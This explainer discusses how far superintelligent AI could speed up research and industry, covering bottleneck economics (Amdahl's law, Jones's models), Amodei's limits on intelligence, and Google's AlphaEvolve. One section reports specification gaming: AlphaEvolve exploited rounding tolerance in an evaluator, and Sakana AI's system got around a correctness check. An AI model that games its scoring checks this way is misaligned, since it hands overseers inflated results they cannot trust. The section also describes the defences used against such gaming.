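# Automating invention, industry and finance with superintelligent AI: how it could work and what would limit it

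## What superintelligence means here, and why cheap thinking may not bring fast progress

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence that would outdo large organisations of people at nearly all cognitive work. Economists, AI researchers and philosophers disagree about what would happen if such a system ran laboratories, factories, supply chains and investment funds. New drugs, materials and machines might arrive much faster, and the wider economy might or might not speed up too. Forecasts range from slightly faster growth to an industrial base that doubles every year.

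Besides thinking, an invention requires running experiments, building factories, getting permits and finding customers. Much of this disagreement is about whether more intelligence would speed up those steps, rather than how intelligent the machines will become.

### AGI and superintelligence

The usual milestone before superintelligence is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work humans do, at a competitive cost. Both terms are loosely defined. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, keeps them loose on purpose because it treats intelligence as a continuum with no sharp steps. It describes AGI as doing about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. That definition leaves out cost, which matters a great deal for economics because a machine that does an engineer's job for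 ten times an engineer's salary will replace few engineers.

Their standard for superintelligence is much higher. A superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it would need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. That is about as many people as work in a whole research field or a large corporation. The definition limits them to 2010 technology because people with better technology could "solve" any problem by first building a superintelligence and then asking it. A superintelligence would also have to outperform such groups in virtually every field. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain. A single superintelligence might well consist of millions of copies of one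 program working at once.

Copying is also one of the main reasons to think that machines would not stop at the human level. Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital minds, all of which grow with computing power. An operator can duplicate an AI with everything it has learned, pause it, and restore it from a backup. Faster chips, or more of them, speed up its thinking, and today's models can already take in several books in seconds. Copies can share what they learn directly, whereas a human expert has to teach each newcomer from the beginning. Digital minds can also have far larger working memories and move to better hardware.

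Genewein and colleagues use computer chips to illustrate what copying artificial researchers could do. By one estimate, keeping up the historical rate of progress in chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many extra people takes years. Running twenty times as many copies of an artificial researcher might take hours if a company diverted computers it already owned, or weeks if it had to install new ones. But Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison covers only the thinking. The artificial researchers would still have to run experiments.

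No superintelligence exists, and the strongest systems of late 2026 do much better at some kinds of work than others. They do well where a machine can check the answer. AlphaProof Nexus, a Google system, solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a computer verified every solution, according to the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, in *ИИ для ученых* (2026). In biology, Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, reports OpenAI's claim that 35 of 322 laboratory-made proteins, about one in nine, attached to their targets after its model GPT-6.2 had designed their shapes. Open-ended research goes much worse. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave nine AI agents 15 open scientific problems each. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed integrity checks, one was complete, and none met the requirements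 specific to its problem. An AI model judged the submissions. Inc. Russia reports that human scientists agreed with it on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time but on research direction every time, so the finding that no submission met its problem's requirements is probably more reliable than the other counts. Newer models have come out since. Results in physical work also vary by task. Google's Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that controls robot arms and hands, sorted metal brackets on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, though 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), points out that Google disclosed neither the number of trials nor the speed of the line. 智东西, in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), reports that in other tests the same model closed a toolbox 93% of the time, moved a hanging mug to a table 75% of the time, and swept rubbish into a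 dustpan 52% of the time.

### The steps from idea to use

Coming up with the idea for a new kind of car battery is only the first of many steps in bringing it to market.

| Step | What it involves for the battery | Mostly |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Seeing that a different chemistry might work | Thinking |
| Design | Choosing the materials, the shape and the manufacturing process | Thinking |
| Test | Making cells, then charging and draining them many times over | Building and waiting |
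| Production | Ordering machines, securing materials, putting up a plant | Building and waiting |
| Permission | Safety certificates, a permit for the plant | Persuading and waiting |
| Adoption | Carmakers redesign their cars; drivers decide to buy them | Persuading and building |

The division isn't exact, because planning a factory and writing a good application to a regulator also take thought. But a superintelligence could do the work in the first two rows by thinking alone, while the other four involve matter or other people. Genewein and colleagues count both real time and physical manipulation among the fundamental limits on any superintelligence. A chemical reaction runs at its own rate, and an experiment on a living organism has to wait for the organism's own processes unless someone can simulate them accurately enough.

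It is easy to underestimate how long adoption takes. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) said that electricity and computers took decades to show up in economic output, partly because firms had to redesign their factories and reorganise before they benefited much.

The mix of steps varies a lot between fields. In mathematics, results can be tested by reasoning alone and don't have to be manufactured, which may be part of why AI has advanced furthest there. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology the most. They expect a smaller speedup in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are expensive or slow.

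### What a project gains when only the thinking gets faster

A bottleneck is a step whose slowness limits the whole process, however fast the other steps become. Computer engineers worked out the arithmetic of bottlenecks in the 1960s to find out how much faster a program would run if many processors shared one part of it while the rest ran as before. The result is called Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl.

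Call p the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and s the factor by which AI speeds the thinking up. The thinking then takes p/s of the original duration and everything else still takes 1 − p. Dividing the old duration by the new one gives Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If thinking takes up 90% of a ten-year project and becomes instantaneous, one year remains, so the project runs 10 times as fast. If thinking takes up only half, five years remain however intelligent the thinker is, so the project runs twice as fast.

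Returns also fall off quickly. In the 90% project, thinking that is ten times faster brings ten years down to 1.9. Making the thinking a further hundred times faster, which sounds like a far greater feat, brings 1.9 years down to about 1.01. Past some point, then, the owner of a superintelligence would do better to spend money on laboratories than on more intelligence. (Another economist, Benjamin Jones, has applied bottleneck reasoning to research itself.)

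The project that is half thinking could still run more than twice as fast, because better thinking might also shrink the other half, which the law treats as fixed. Suppose the five remaining years consist of five year-long rounds of testing, because the first four designs fail. A designer good enough to succeed on the first attempt needs only one round. The whole project then takes one year and runs ten times faster, the same as in the 90% case, even though each test still takes a year.

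Simulation can also shorten the waiting. *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (Infobae, 2026) describes how Google already does this for its robots. The model Gemini 4 Argon builds a digital copy of a filmed scene and generates thousands of simulated trials in it. These trials help the robots, which also learn from real demonstrations, master new objects sooner. How far this carries over to batteries or human bodies depends on how accurate the simulations are, which depends on measurements somebody has to make.

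Amdahl's law also describes how long one project takes, not how many projects finish in a year. A million artificial researchers could work on thousands of battery designs at once. Each design would still need its year of testing, but more designs would be finished each year if there were thousands of test benches.

### Weak links and substitution

Economists have a more general way to think about this, which covers output as well as time. They measure how easily more of one input makes up for less of another, which they call the elasticity of substitution. Two brands of flour substitute almost perfectly, because a baker can use either one. Left and right shoes do not substitute at all, because a thousand left shoes and one right shoe still make only one pair. Most inputs fall somewhere in between. If the elasticity is one or higher, adding enough of the abundant input can raise output without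 limit. If it is below one, every input is essential and the scarce ones limit how high output can go.

Tasks that combine in this second way are weak links, as in a chain. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger. Better engines or computers would not have prevented its loss in 1986, because the cause was rubber seals, called O-rings, that had become brittle in the cold.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build this into a formula for total output Y, where Yᵢ is the output of task i and σ is the elasticity, which they set below one:

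Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

With two tasks and σ at one half, the formula reduces to Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If each task yields 2 units, total output is 1. If the first task yields an infinite amount, total output rises only to 2, as in Amdahl's law with p at 50%.

The gain from AI depends heavily on how low the elasticity, σ, is. Suppose cognitive labour made up half of all inputs by value, and AI supplied unlimited amounts of it while the other half stayed fixed. Output would double with σ at 0.5 but rise by only 19% with σ at 0.2. The same 19% figure appears in an illustrative calculation by the economist Charles Jones, co-author of the formula, which the blog Conversable Economist recounts in *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). The gain is also small when the input's share is small. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited free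 software would make the country roughly 2% richer.

The history of computing gives some reason to think that the elasticity is low. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. In his San Francisco talk, Jones also noted that the share of US output that goes to computers fell from about 3% to 2% over the past 25 years, even as computers spread everywhere. If computing could easily replace other things, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the share rose during the 1990s and because people still had to decide which hypothesis to test, a limit that an AI able to make those decisions would remove.

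### Two rival expectations

People on both sides of the argument accept that AI will keep improving quickly, but some of them expect its effect on the economy to look modest for a decade or two. They argue that new technologies spread slowly and that the large gains will come only after machines have taken over nearly all the weak links. US income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet, and AI may simply keep that trend going.

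MacAskill and Moorhouse, by contrast, think that once AI can do the work of human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress will probably happen in less than ten years, followed by explosive industrial growth.

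## How far unlimited intelligence could speed up research

Fitting a century of technological progress into ten years would require research to run about ten times as fast as it does now. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University (not the Charles Jones who helped write the weak-links formula), studied what this would take in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He finds that infinitely good machines would make research little more than twice as fast if they did only the tasks that machines do today. For a tenfold gain, AI would have to take over about half of the work that human researchers do now.

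Both results depend on how strongly the slow parts of research hold back the fast ones, which is hard to measure. They also assume research will keep needing the same kinds of experiments, and a superior mind might change that.

### A research budget divided between people and machines

Jones imagines a laboratory trying to improve something, such as the efficiency of a solar cell or the survival rate for a cancer, as fast as it can on a fixed budget. The work consists of many tasks, all of which people can do and some of which machines can do. Machines include AI as well as microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators. The laboratory gives a task to a machine only if the machine gets more done per dollar than a person would.

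Three things then determine the pace: the share of tasks that machines do, how productive the machines are at those tasks, and a number called θ (theta), which measures the strength of the bottlenecks. If r stands for the output at each task, then

rate of progress = A × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

A is a scaling factor that depends on how far the field has already come, and θ sets the type of average. With θ at 1 it is the ordinary average, in which strong performance at one task makes up for weak performance at another. With θ at −1 it is the harmonic mean, in which the weakest performances count most. The elasticity of substitution equals 1/(1 − θ), so a θ of −1 means an elasticity of one half, as in the earlier example where unlimited output at one of two tasks only doubled the total. Jones summarized this effect as "Bottlenecks kill infinities" in a 2026 talk, *AI in Research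 & Development*.

Jones sets θ at −1 in his worked examples. In official statistics, about two thirds of research spending goes to labour. He treats the remaining third as spending on machines, though he points out that much of it pays for buildings and materials.

If machines became infinitely productive at everything they already do, research would run 2.25 times as fast. When θ is −1 and the laboratory has divided its money well, machine tasks account for a third of what slows research down, the same as their share of the budget. Removing that third would make research 1.5 times as fast, as Amdahl's law predicts. The machine work would also be free, so the laboratory could move that third of its budget to the human tasks and do 1.5 times as much of each, bringing the total speedup to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

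The second step only works if the laboratory can hire more researchers at today's wages. Jones takes wages as given because research is only about 3% of the economy. That seems fine for a single laboratory, but if every laboratory tried to hire the same specialists at once, their pay would rise and the gain would be closer to 1.5.

Most of the gain comes from the first hundredfold improvement in the machines' productivity, which would make research 2.04 times as fast. Infinitely productive machines would make it 2.25 times as fast, only about a tenth faster again. The laboratory could get the same 2.25-fold speedup by spending 2.25 times as much money, because progress in this model is proportional to the budget.

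Even a 2.25-fold speedup is probably too high for AI alone, since better software doesn't make a telescope infinitely productive. If AI does only half of the machine tasks and the rest stay the same, research runs at most 1.44 times as fast. That would still matter a lot over time. Productivity growth of 1.8% a year has been enough to transform living standards since the Industrial Revolution. Growth 1.44 times as fast would be 2.6% a year, and Jones calculates that 150 years of that would make people about 50 times as well off as today. At 1.8%, they would be about 15 times as well off.

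### What happens when AI takes over the researchers' tasks

Larger gains require AI to do things that people do now. Suppose that AI takes over some of the human tasks, and that all machines, old and new, are infinitely productive. Then only the tasks that people keep can slow research down. Call the share of today's human tasks that people keep ρ (rho). People account for two thirds of the delay to begin with, so

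speed-up = 1 / (⅔ × ρ)²

The square is there because removing a task saves time and also frees money for the other tasks, which is also why 1.5 appeared twice above. If AI takes over 25% of human tasks, ρ is 0.75 and research runs up to 4 times as fast. If AI takes over 90%, research runs up to 225 times as fast. A tenfold speedup requires AI to take over about 53%, which Jones rounds to half.

These last three figures assume that every instrument in the laboratory improves without limit along with the AI. Jones warns that such gains would be "further out of reach" if telescopes, microscopes and centrifuges remained an important part of the machine work, and his formulas can be used to calculate how much further. The middle column of the table below gives the results if all machines become infinitely productive. The right-hand column gives the results if half of today's machine tasks stay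 as they are, as in the 1.44 example. The figures 2.25, 4, 225 and 1.44 are Jones's own, and the rest follow from his formulas.

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Greatest speed-up if all machines improve without limit | Greatest speed-up if half of today's machine tasks do not improve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 9 | 4 |
| 90% | 225 | 18 |
| All | No limit | 36 |

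If half of the machine tasks did not improve, AI would have to take over about 78% of human tasks to speed research up tenfold. If none of today's machines improved, replacing every human researcher with a free and infinitely productive AI would speed research up only ninefold.

How many research tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does each one. Suppose machines do half of all research tasks today. If AI takes over 60% of the tasks humans still do, machines would need to be roughly a hundred times as productive as now to make research ten times as fast. If it takes over 80%, they would need to be only about ten times as productive. But automating more tasks without improving the machines doesn't help much either. If machines did every task but were no better value than today's, research would run 2.25 times as fast, because the machines would still cost money to run.

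The share of tasks that AI could take over is much larger in mathematics than in experimental fields such as drug development. Jones suggests measuring this share by breaking real projects into small tasks and having both people and AI attempt them. PaperBench, a similar test, divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks. The best AI system could do 21% of them when the test came out in 2025. That result is now old, and it comes from a field where experiments run on computers.

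These multiples also describe only the initial jump. In computer chips and in the economy as a whole, each further percentage gain has taken more research than the one before, so Jones expects a surge in AI to have larger effects at first than later.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

The results depend heavily on θ. If it were −½ instead of −1, making machines infinitely productive at the tasks they already do would speed up research by a factor of 3.4 rather than 2.25. A tenfold gain would then require AI to take over only about 30% of human tasks. If θ were zero, the speedup would have no upper limit.

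Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, use a formula without an upper limit. They divide scientific work into four stages (finding questions, generating ideas, designing a solution and testing it) and multiply the productivity of each stage together. A weak stage, which they call a bottleneck, lowers the product, but making the idea stage ten times as productive still makes science ten times as productive, even if testing never improves. They still expect nothing like an explosion, because they assume that for the next ten years or so AI will struggle with tasks that require human judgement, especially where data are sparse. This assumption seems sensible for AI as a tool, but it can't hold for a superintelligence, which would by definition have better judgement than people.

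The best direct evidence for a negative θ comes from a 2019 study of research teams by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They measured how well each team member's usual citation record predicts the impact of a joint paper or patent. According to the abstract, quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *Watch out for the weakies!* (2019), the less-cited members predict it better than the more-cited ones, and a team's impact typically lies near the harmonic average of its members' records. Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated θ separately for hundreds of fields and found that it was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field.

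This evidence is limited because it varies the people and not the machines, as Jones acknowledges in a footnote. A mediocre co-author may hold a paper back in ways that a slow centrifuge doesn't, because the co-author may have written half of the argument, while a laboratory can buy a second centrifuge or find a method that doesn't need one. So the study makes a good case that research has bottlenecks, but it is a rather indirect source for the exact value used in the calculations above.

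Jones also draws on the history of research tools. A statistics program can run a regression on a million observations in seconds, which he estimates would take him a lifetime by hand. Yet he sees no sign that economists learn about the economy ten times as fast as they used to, though he admits nobody quite knows how to measure this. Telescopes and microscopes improved on the human eye by a practically infinite factor, but astronomers still struggle to understand dark matter. Even with AlphaFold, designing a drug takes many more steps, most of them experimental.

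In each of these cases a machine became extremely good at a few tasks while people went on doing the others. That supports Jones's low figures for narrow AI, but it is much weaker evidence about a system that could do nearly everything a researcher does. Particle physics, which the economist Bronwyn Hall discusses in a comment on Jones's paper, is a more worrying example for optimists. Computers took over essential calculations there, but people went on doing a large share of the important tasks. New tools may create new work for people, in which case ρ would fall more slowly than AI's takeover of the old tasks would suggest.

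Where one failure ruins the whole project, as with Challenger's O-rings, θ must be zero or lower. An AI that gets 98% of the questions right does very well on an exam, which uses the ordinary average, but in a research project the other 2% could make the whole project fail.

### The marginal returns to intelligence

Jones takes the phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Economists speak of the marginal returns to labour or capital, meaning how much a little more of it adds to output. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei proposes asking, in the same way, how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon.

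In Jones's model, a 1% improvement in the productivity of machines speeds research up by 1% times the machines' share of spending, or about a third of a percent at present. The return shrinks as machines improve, because their work gets cheaper and takes up less of the budget. After a hundredfold improvement at their existing tasks, machines would account for about 5% of spending, and a further 1% improvement would speed research up by only a twentieth of a percent.

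Amodei expects five things to limit a very intelligent AI. The first is the speed of the outside world, and many experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The second is missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that a superintelligence could do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Third, some systems are chaotic, so nobody can predict them far ahead. Fourth, people impose limits through laws, habits and the requirements of clinical trials. The fifth limit is physical laws, which prevent travel faster than light and set a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information.

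Amodei thinks these limits would be severe at first, but that AI would gradually find ways around most of them, though not around the laws of physics. It might learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals, design instruments to collect missing data, or even help reform the rules for trials. Probably the biggest difference between his approach and Jones's is that Jones's uses a fixed θ and a fixed list of tasks, so it can't capture this gradual change.

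Amodei's best evidence that intelligence is sometimes the scarce input is CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system it relies on, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes in general. If Amodei is right, most of that delay came from nobody having made the connection, rather than from slow experiments. He thinks there may be hundreds of such discoveries still to make, and that researchers could pursue many of them at once because they don't depend on one another.

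Amodei and Jones disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Amodei has in mind an AI that analyses data, plans experiments, operates laboratory robots and tells human assistants what to do, so it would take over most of the tasks that Jones counts as human. Jones's reply, that even millions of artificial geniuses would not speed research up tenfold, assumes that θ is −1 and that computers alone cannot do more than half of the human research tasks. Much therefore depends on whether AI can run the laboratory in addition to reasoning about the research.

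### Could better thinking replace experiments?

*Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down by the need to do physical experiments?*, an online explainer, argues that human scientists may need so many experiments only because they learn so little from each. It adds that a superintelligence could use simulations, run many experiments in parallel, and do experiments at the scale of nanometres, where things happen fast because the distances are so short. The superintelligence could also look through all the possible routes to a technology and pick the one that needs the least testing, even if no human would have chosen it.

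The best-known version of the argument is a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker, one each second, in a pattern that encodes a single picture in about four million bits. By the time a second picture arrives ten years later, scientists have two leading theories of what the first one shows, and the second rules one of them out. After the third, they revise the physics they have worked out for the senders' universe. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. Much later, the humans trick the senders, who are slow and not very bright, into mixing chemicals that build tiny machines. All of this takes half a billion years for the humans, which is three days for the senders.

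In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, humanity stands in for the superintelligence and has ages to think about each scrap of data. He concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though not necessarily as the most likely one.

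Information theory gives this some support. On average, a yes-or-no result can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Finding the right one among a million equally likely hypotheses takes at least 20 such results, since halving a million 20 times leaves about one. A billion hypotheses would take only 30. In principle, a laboratory could get all 20 results at once by numbering the hypotheses in binary and designing each experiment to reveal one digit. Scientists usually need far more experiments than that, so there may be a lot of room for improvement.

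Twenty is the minimum, and it applies only if every experiment splits the possibilities evenly, every result is correct, and the truth is among the million hypotheses. Real measurements are noisy. If each result has a 10% chance of being wrong, the minimum rises to about 38, and at 40%, which is little better than a coin toss, it is nearly 700. Amodei, who used to measure proteins in cells, writes that even very large biological datasets leave out which type of cell a protein came from, or where in the cell it was. A superintelligence could design cleaner measurements, but somebody would still have to build the instruments and take the measurements.

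Some data are also useless for the question at hand because, as Yudkowsky grants, they have no correlation with the quantity being studied. The falling apple comes close to being such a case. At the Earth's surface, the predictions of general relativity differ from Newton's by about one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to show. A sufficiently imaginative mind might well think of relativity while watching the apple, but it would have no good reason to believe it. The explainer argues that confirming a theory often takes little more information than thinking of it, and correctly points out that general relativity explained existing physics well before anyone tested it specifically. But existing physics included decades of careful measurements of Mercury's orbit. The characters in Yudkowsky's story also had to wait for more pictures, and they learned a great deal from reading about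 the aliens' own experiments.

In chaotic systems, small measurement errors grow exponentially, so more data help little. If errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only about ten days. Engineers can often get around this by choosing a design that behaves predictably, and intelligence might avoid some experiments this way. This is harder in medicine, because doctors have to work with the human body as it is.

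Simulation also has limits. Yudkowsky's theoretical ideal is a mind with infinite computing power that simulates every possible universe with simple physics, but a real superintelligence would have far less computing power. Exactly simulating even 300 interacting quantum particles, each with just two possible states, would generally require an ordinary computer to track more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Approximations can do much better. AlphaFold predicts most protein shapes without simulating the physics in detail, and it outdid decades of work by people who tried to simulate it. But it learned from many thousands of shapes that biologists had measured in laboratories, so it too depended on earlier experiments.

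None of these replies shows that scientists today run close to the fewest experiments possible. If a superintelligence needed only a quarter as many, the effect in Jones's model would be the same as making every instrument four times as productive, and the limit of 36 in the table would become 144. The number of experiments that better thinking could save probably varies even more between fields than the share of cognitive work does. It could perhaps save a chemist from running nearly all of ten thousand tests on compounds chosen more or less at random, but it would save none for a particle physicist who has no accelerator powerful enough to test a theory.

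## Designing algorithms, chips and machines by computer: AlphaEvolve

A computer can both propose and test some designs, so they never need a laboratory. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better computer programs, is probably the best-known example of this approach. It has beaten a mathematical record from 1969 and made Google's data centres slightly more efficient. Chips, aircraft and engines are also designed on computers, but someone has to build them before anyone can be sure they work.

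### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, leave it to the user to decide what counts as a good solution. The user supplies a working program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that may change. The user also writes an evaluator, a second program that runs each candidate and gives it a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It picks an earlier program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
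2. A language model proposes changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The new program goes into the database, where good programs are more likely to serve as starting points for later rounds.

The database also keeps a varied set of programs, since a mediocre one may contain an idea that proves useful later. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations. Older systems of this kind used hand-written rules to change programs, whereas a language model can suggest the sort of change a good programmer might try.

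A better model helps even if the evaluator stays the same. Novikov and colleagues used a small, fast model for most proposals and a stronger model for occasional better ones. The results got worse when they removed the stronger model, and also when the model had to start from the same program every time.

All this is practical because candidates can be tested quickly, without building anything. Many evaluations take seconds. Some take around 100 hours of computing, but AlphaEvolve can split those between many machines and discard weak candidates after a short first test. Novikov and colleagues say that tasks requiring experiments by hand are out of scope.

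### What it has found

Multiplying two 4×4 grids of numbers (matrices) the school way takes 64 multiplications. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48. Unlike earlier methods that needed fewer than 49, AlphaEvolve's also works when each entry is itself a block of a larger matrix, so the reduction compounds. For a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns, a computer can apply the method five levels deep, which takes about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's, since (48/49)⁵ is about 0.90. AlphaEvolve's method relied on complex numbers, but a catalogue at the University of Lille lists a later version by Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic that doesn't need them.

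AlphaEvolve set records for 14 matrix sizes in all. Novikov and colleagues also tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, where it matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. Many of the improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, for example, it fitted 593 spheres around a central one, one more than the previous record.

The gains in Google's own computing came from more ordinary engineering. AI chips multiply large matrices by cutting them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on many details of the hardware. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the size that made one important operation 23% faster on average than the rule Google's experts had written. This cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the operation must have originally taken up about a twentieth of the training time. Novikov and colleagues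 say the work took days instead of several months, while Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says it took days instead of weeks.

AlphaEvolve improved the rule that Google's data centres use to decide which machine gets each new job. A machine that runs out of memory can't take more jobs, even if its processor is half idle. The new rule is only a few lines long. It favours machines that have plenty of room and on which the job would use similar shares of the free memory and the free processor time, so that neither runs out early. Compared with the previous rule, it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

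The chip result was more modest. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily, and Google put the change into an upcoming version of its AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). But the software that Google's engineers use later in the design process found the same improvement independently, so the finished chip may be no better than it would have been without AlphaEvolve.

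Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system has since become a regular tool for designing TPUs, and that it proposed another, counterintuitive circuit that went into the next generation. The report doesn't give figures for how much that circuit saves. It says AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what to keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months, and cut unnecessary writing to storage in one of Google's databases by 20%. A logistics company, FM Logistic, got routes 10.4% more efficient than its previous best. All these figures come from Google and its customers. Google opened the system to all its cloud customers in July (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). The method doesn't seem hard to copy, since *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, matched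 or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 test problems. Google's newer work pairs teams of AI agents with formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a result is correct. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) applies this to quantum algorithms for chemistry and fusion.

AlphaEvolve has also worked on a more theoretical question about matrices. As n gets very large, the number of steps needed to multiply two n×n matrices grows roughly as n to some power, and mathematicians have spent decades trying to find the lowest possible power. The school method gives 3, Strassen's gives 2.81, and the record by 2025 was 2.371339. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered it to 2.371177. About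 40% of that tiny gain came from AlphaEvolve and the rest from a better optimisation program that the team wrote first.

A few months later OpenAI proved that the power is at most 2.25, an improvement about 750 times as large. Its proof started from a different kind of identity, for multiplying polynomials. AlphaEvolve's evaluator rewarded only better solutions to an optimisation problem that earlier mathematicians had set up, so nothing steered the search towards other approaches. In *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, Pass (2026) then turned OpenAI's abstract proof into an explicit algorithm. He warns that the constants hidden in its running time are enormous, so it won't speed up matrix multiplication on any real computer.

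### When the score is only a proxy

The power of n is therefore a very poor guide for an engineer who wants faster software, even though it is an exact answer to the mathematician's question. Most engineering scores have this problem to some degree, because they stand in for something harder to measure. Where the two differ, a strong search will find solutions that raise the score without improving what it stands for.

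Terence Tao, a mathematician who has worked with AlphaEvolve, described such a case on his blog in 2025. He and his colleagues wanted a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four others. Their evaluator treated distances as equal if they differed only by a tiny rounding error, so AlphaEvolve put many corners in almost the same place. The same thing can happen with commercial software. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that an AI system had made some programs for graphics chips 10 to 100 times faster, but it had to withdraw some claims after outsiders found that the system had got around the correctness check.

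The more candidates a search tries, the more likely it is to exploit a flaw in the evaluator. Suppose one candidate in a million triggers a flaw that earns it a huge score. A search through a thousand candidates has a 0.1% chance of finding one, while a search through ten million almost certainly will, and will then report the faulty candidate as its best result. A superintelligence might find such flaws sooner by reading the evaluator and working out where it fails. It could also point them out, if it were trying to solve the user's real problem rather than to get a high score.

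Even if an evaluator has no major flaws, the top-scoring design's score will overstate its quality. If the true quality of a thousand designs and the random error in their scores both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring design will score about 4.6 on average, but its true quality will be only about 2.3. With perfect scores, the search would have found a design with a true quality of about 3.2.

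There are good defences against solutions that score well but don't work. For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve's evaluator rounds every number to the nearest whole or half before checking the answer, so a method that is only approximately right can't pass. A simulator scored the data-centre rule, but Google then tested it on recent workloads that the search had not seen, and measurements after the launch confirmed the gain. For a low-level program that runs inside many AI models, the evaluator compared outputs on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was right for every possible input.

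Building these defences takes work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. Better AI could do much of this work too, but testing ideas will probably get cheaper more slowly than generating them. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a given AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, mostly because software becomes more efficient, while hardware alone gets only about 1.5 times cheaper. If both rates held for ten years, generating ideas would become about a million times cheaper, but a simulation that gained only from better hardware would become about 60 times cheaper. A test that requires building something might not get cheaper at all.

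### From a chip design to working silicon

Much of an engineering project, such as developing a new chip, lies outside the search. The times below are rough, illustrative figures for a large, advanced chip. In practice the first three stages overlap, and some projects go much faster. Google designed, built and installed its first TPU in 15 months.

| Stage | What happens | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
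| Logic design | Engineers decide what the chip should do and describe its circuits in code | 6 months |
| Checking | They simulate the circuits and prove parts of them correct | 6 months |
| Layout | They decide where every component goes and how the wires run | 4 months |
| Tape-out and masks | They send the final design to the factory, which makes the stencils for printing it | 1 month |
| Fabrication | The factory builds up the chip in many layers | 3 months |
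| Packaging and testing | Engineers mount the chips, run software on them and look for faults | 4 months |

Checking takes so long because nobody can try every input. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years. Engineers use mathematical proofs to check small circuits like this one, but proving that a whole processor does what its designers intended is much harder.

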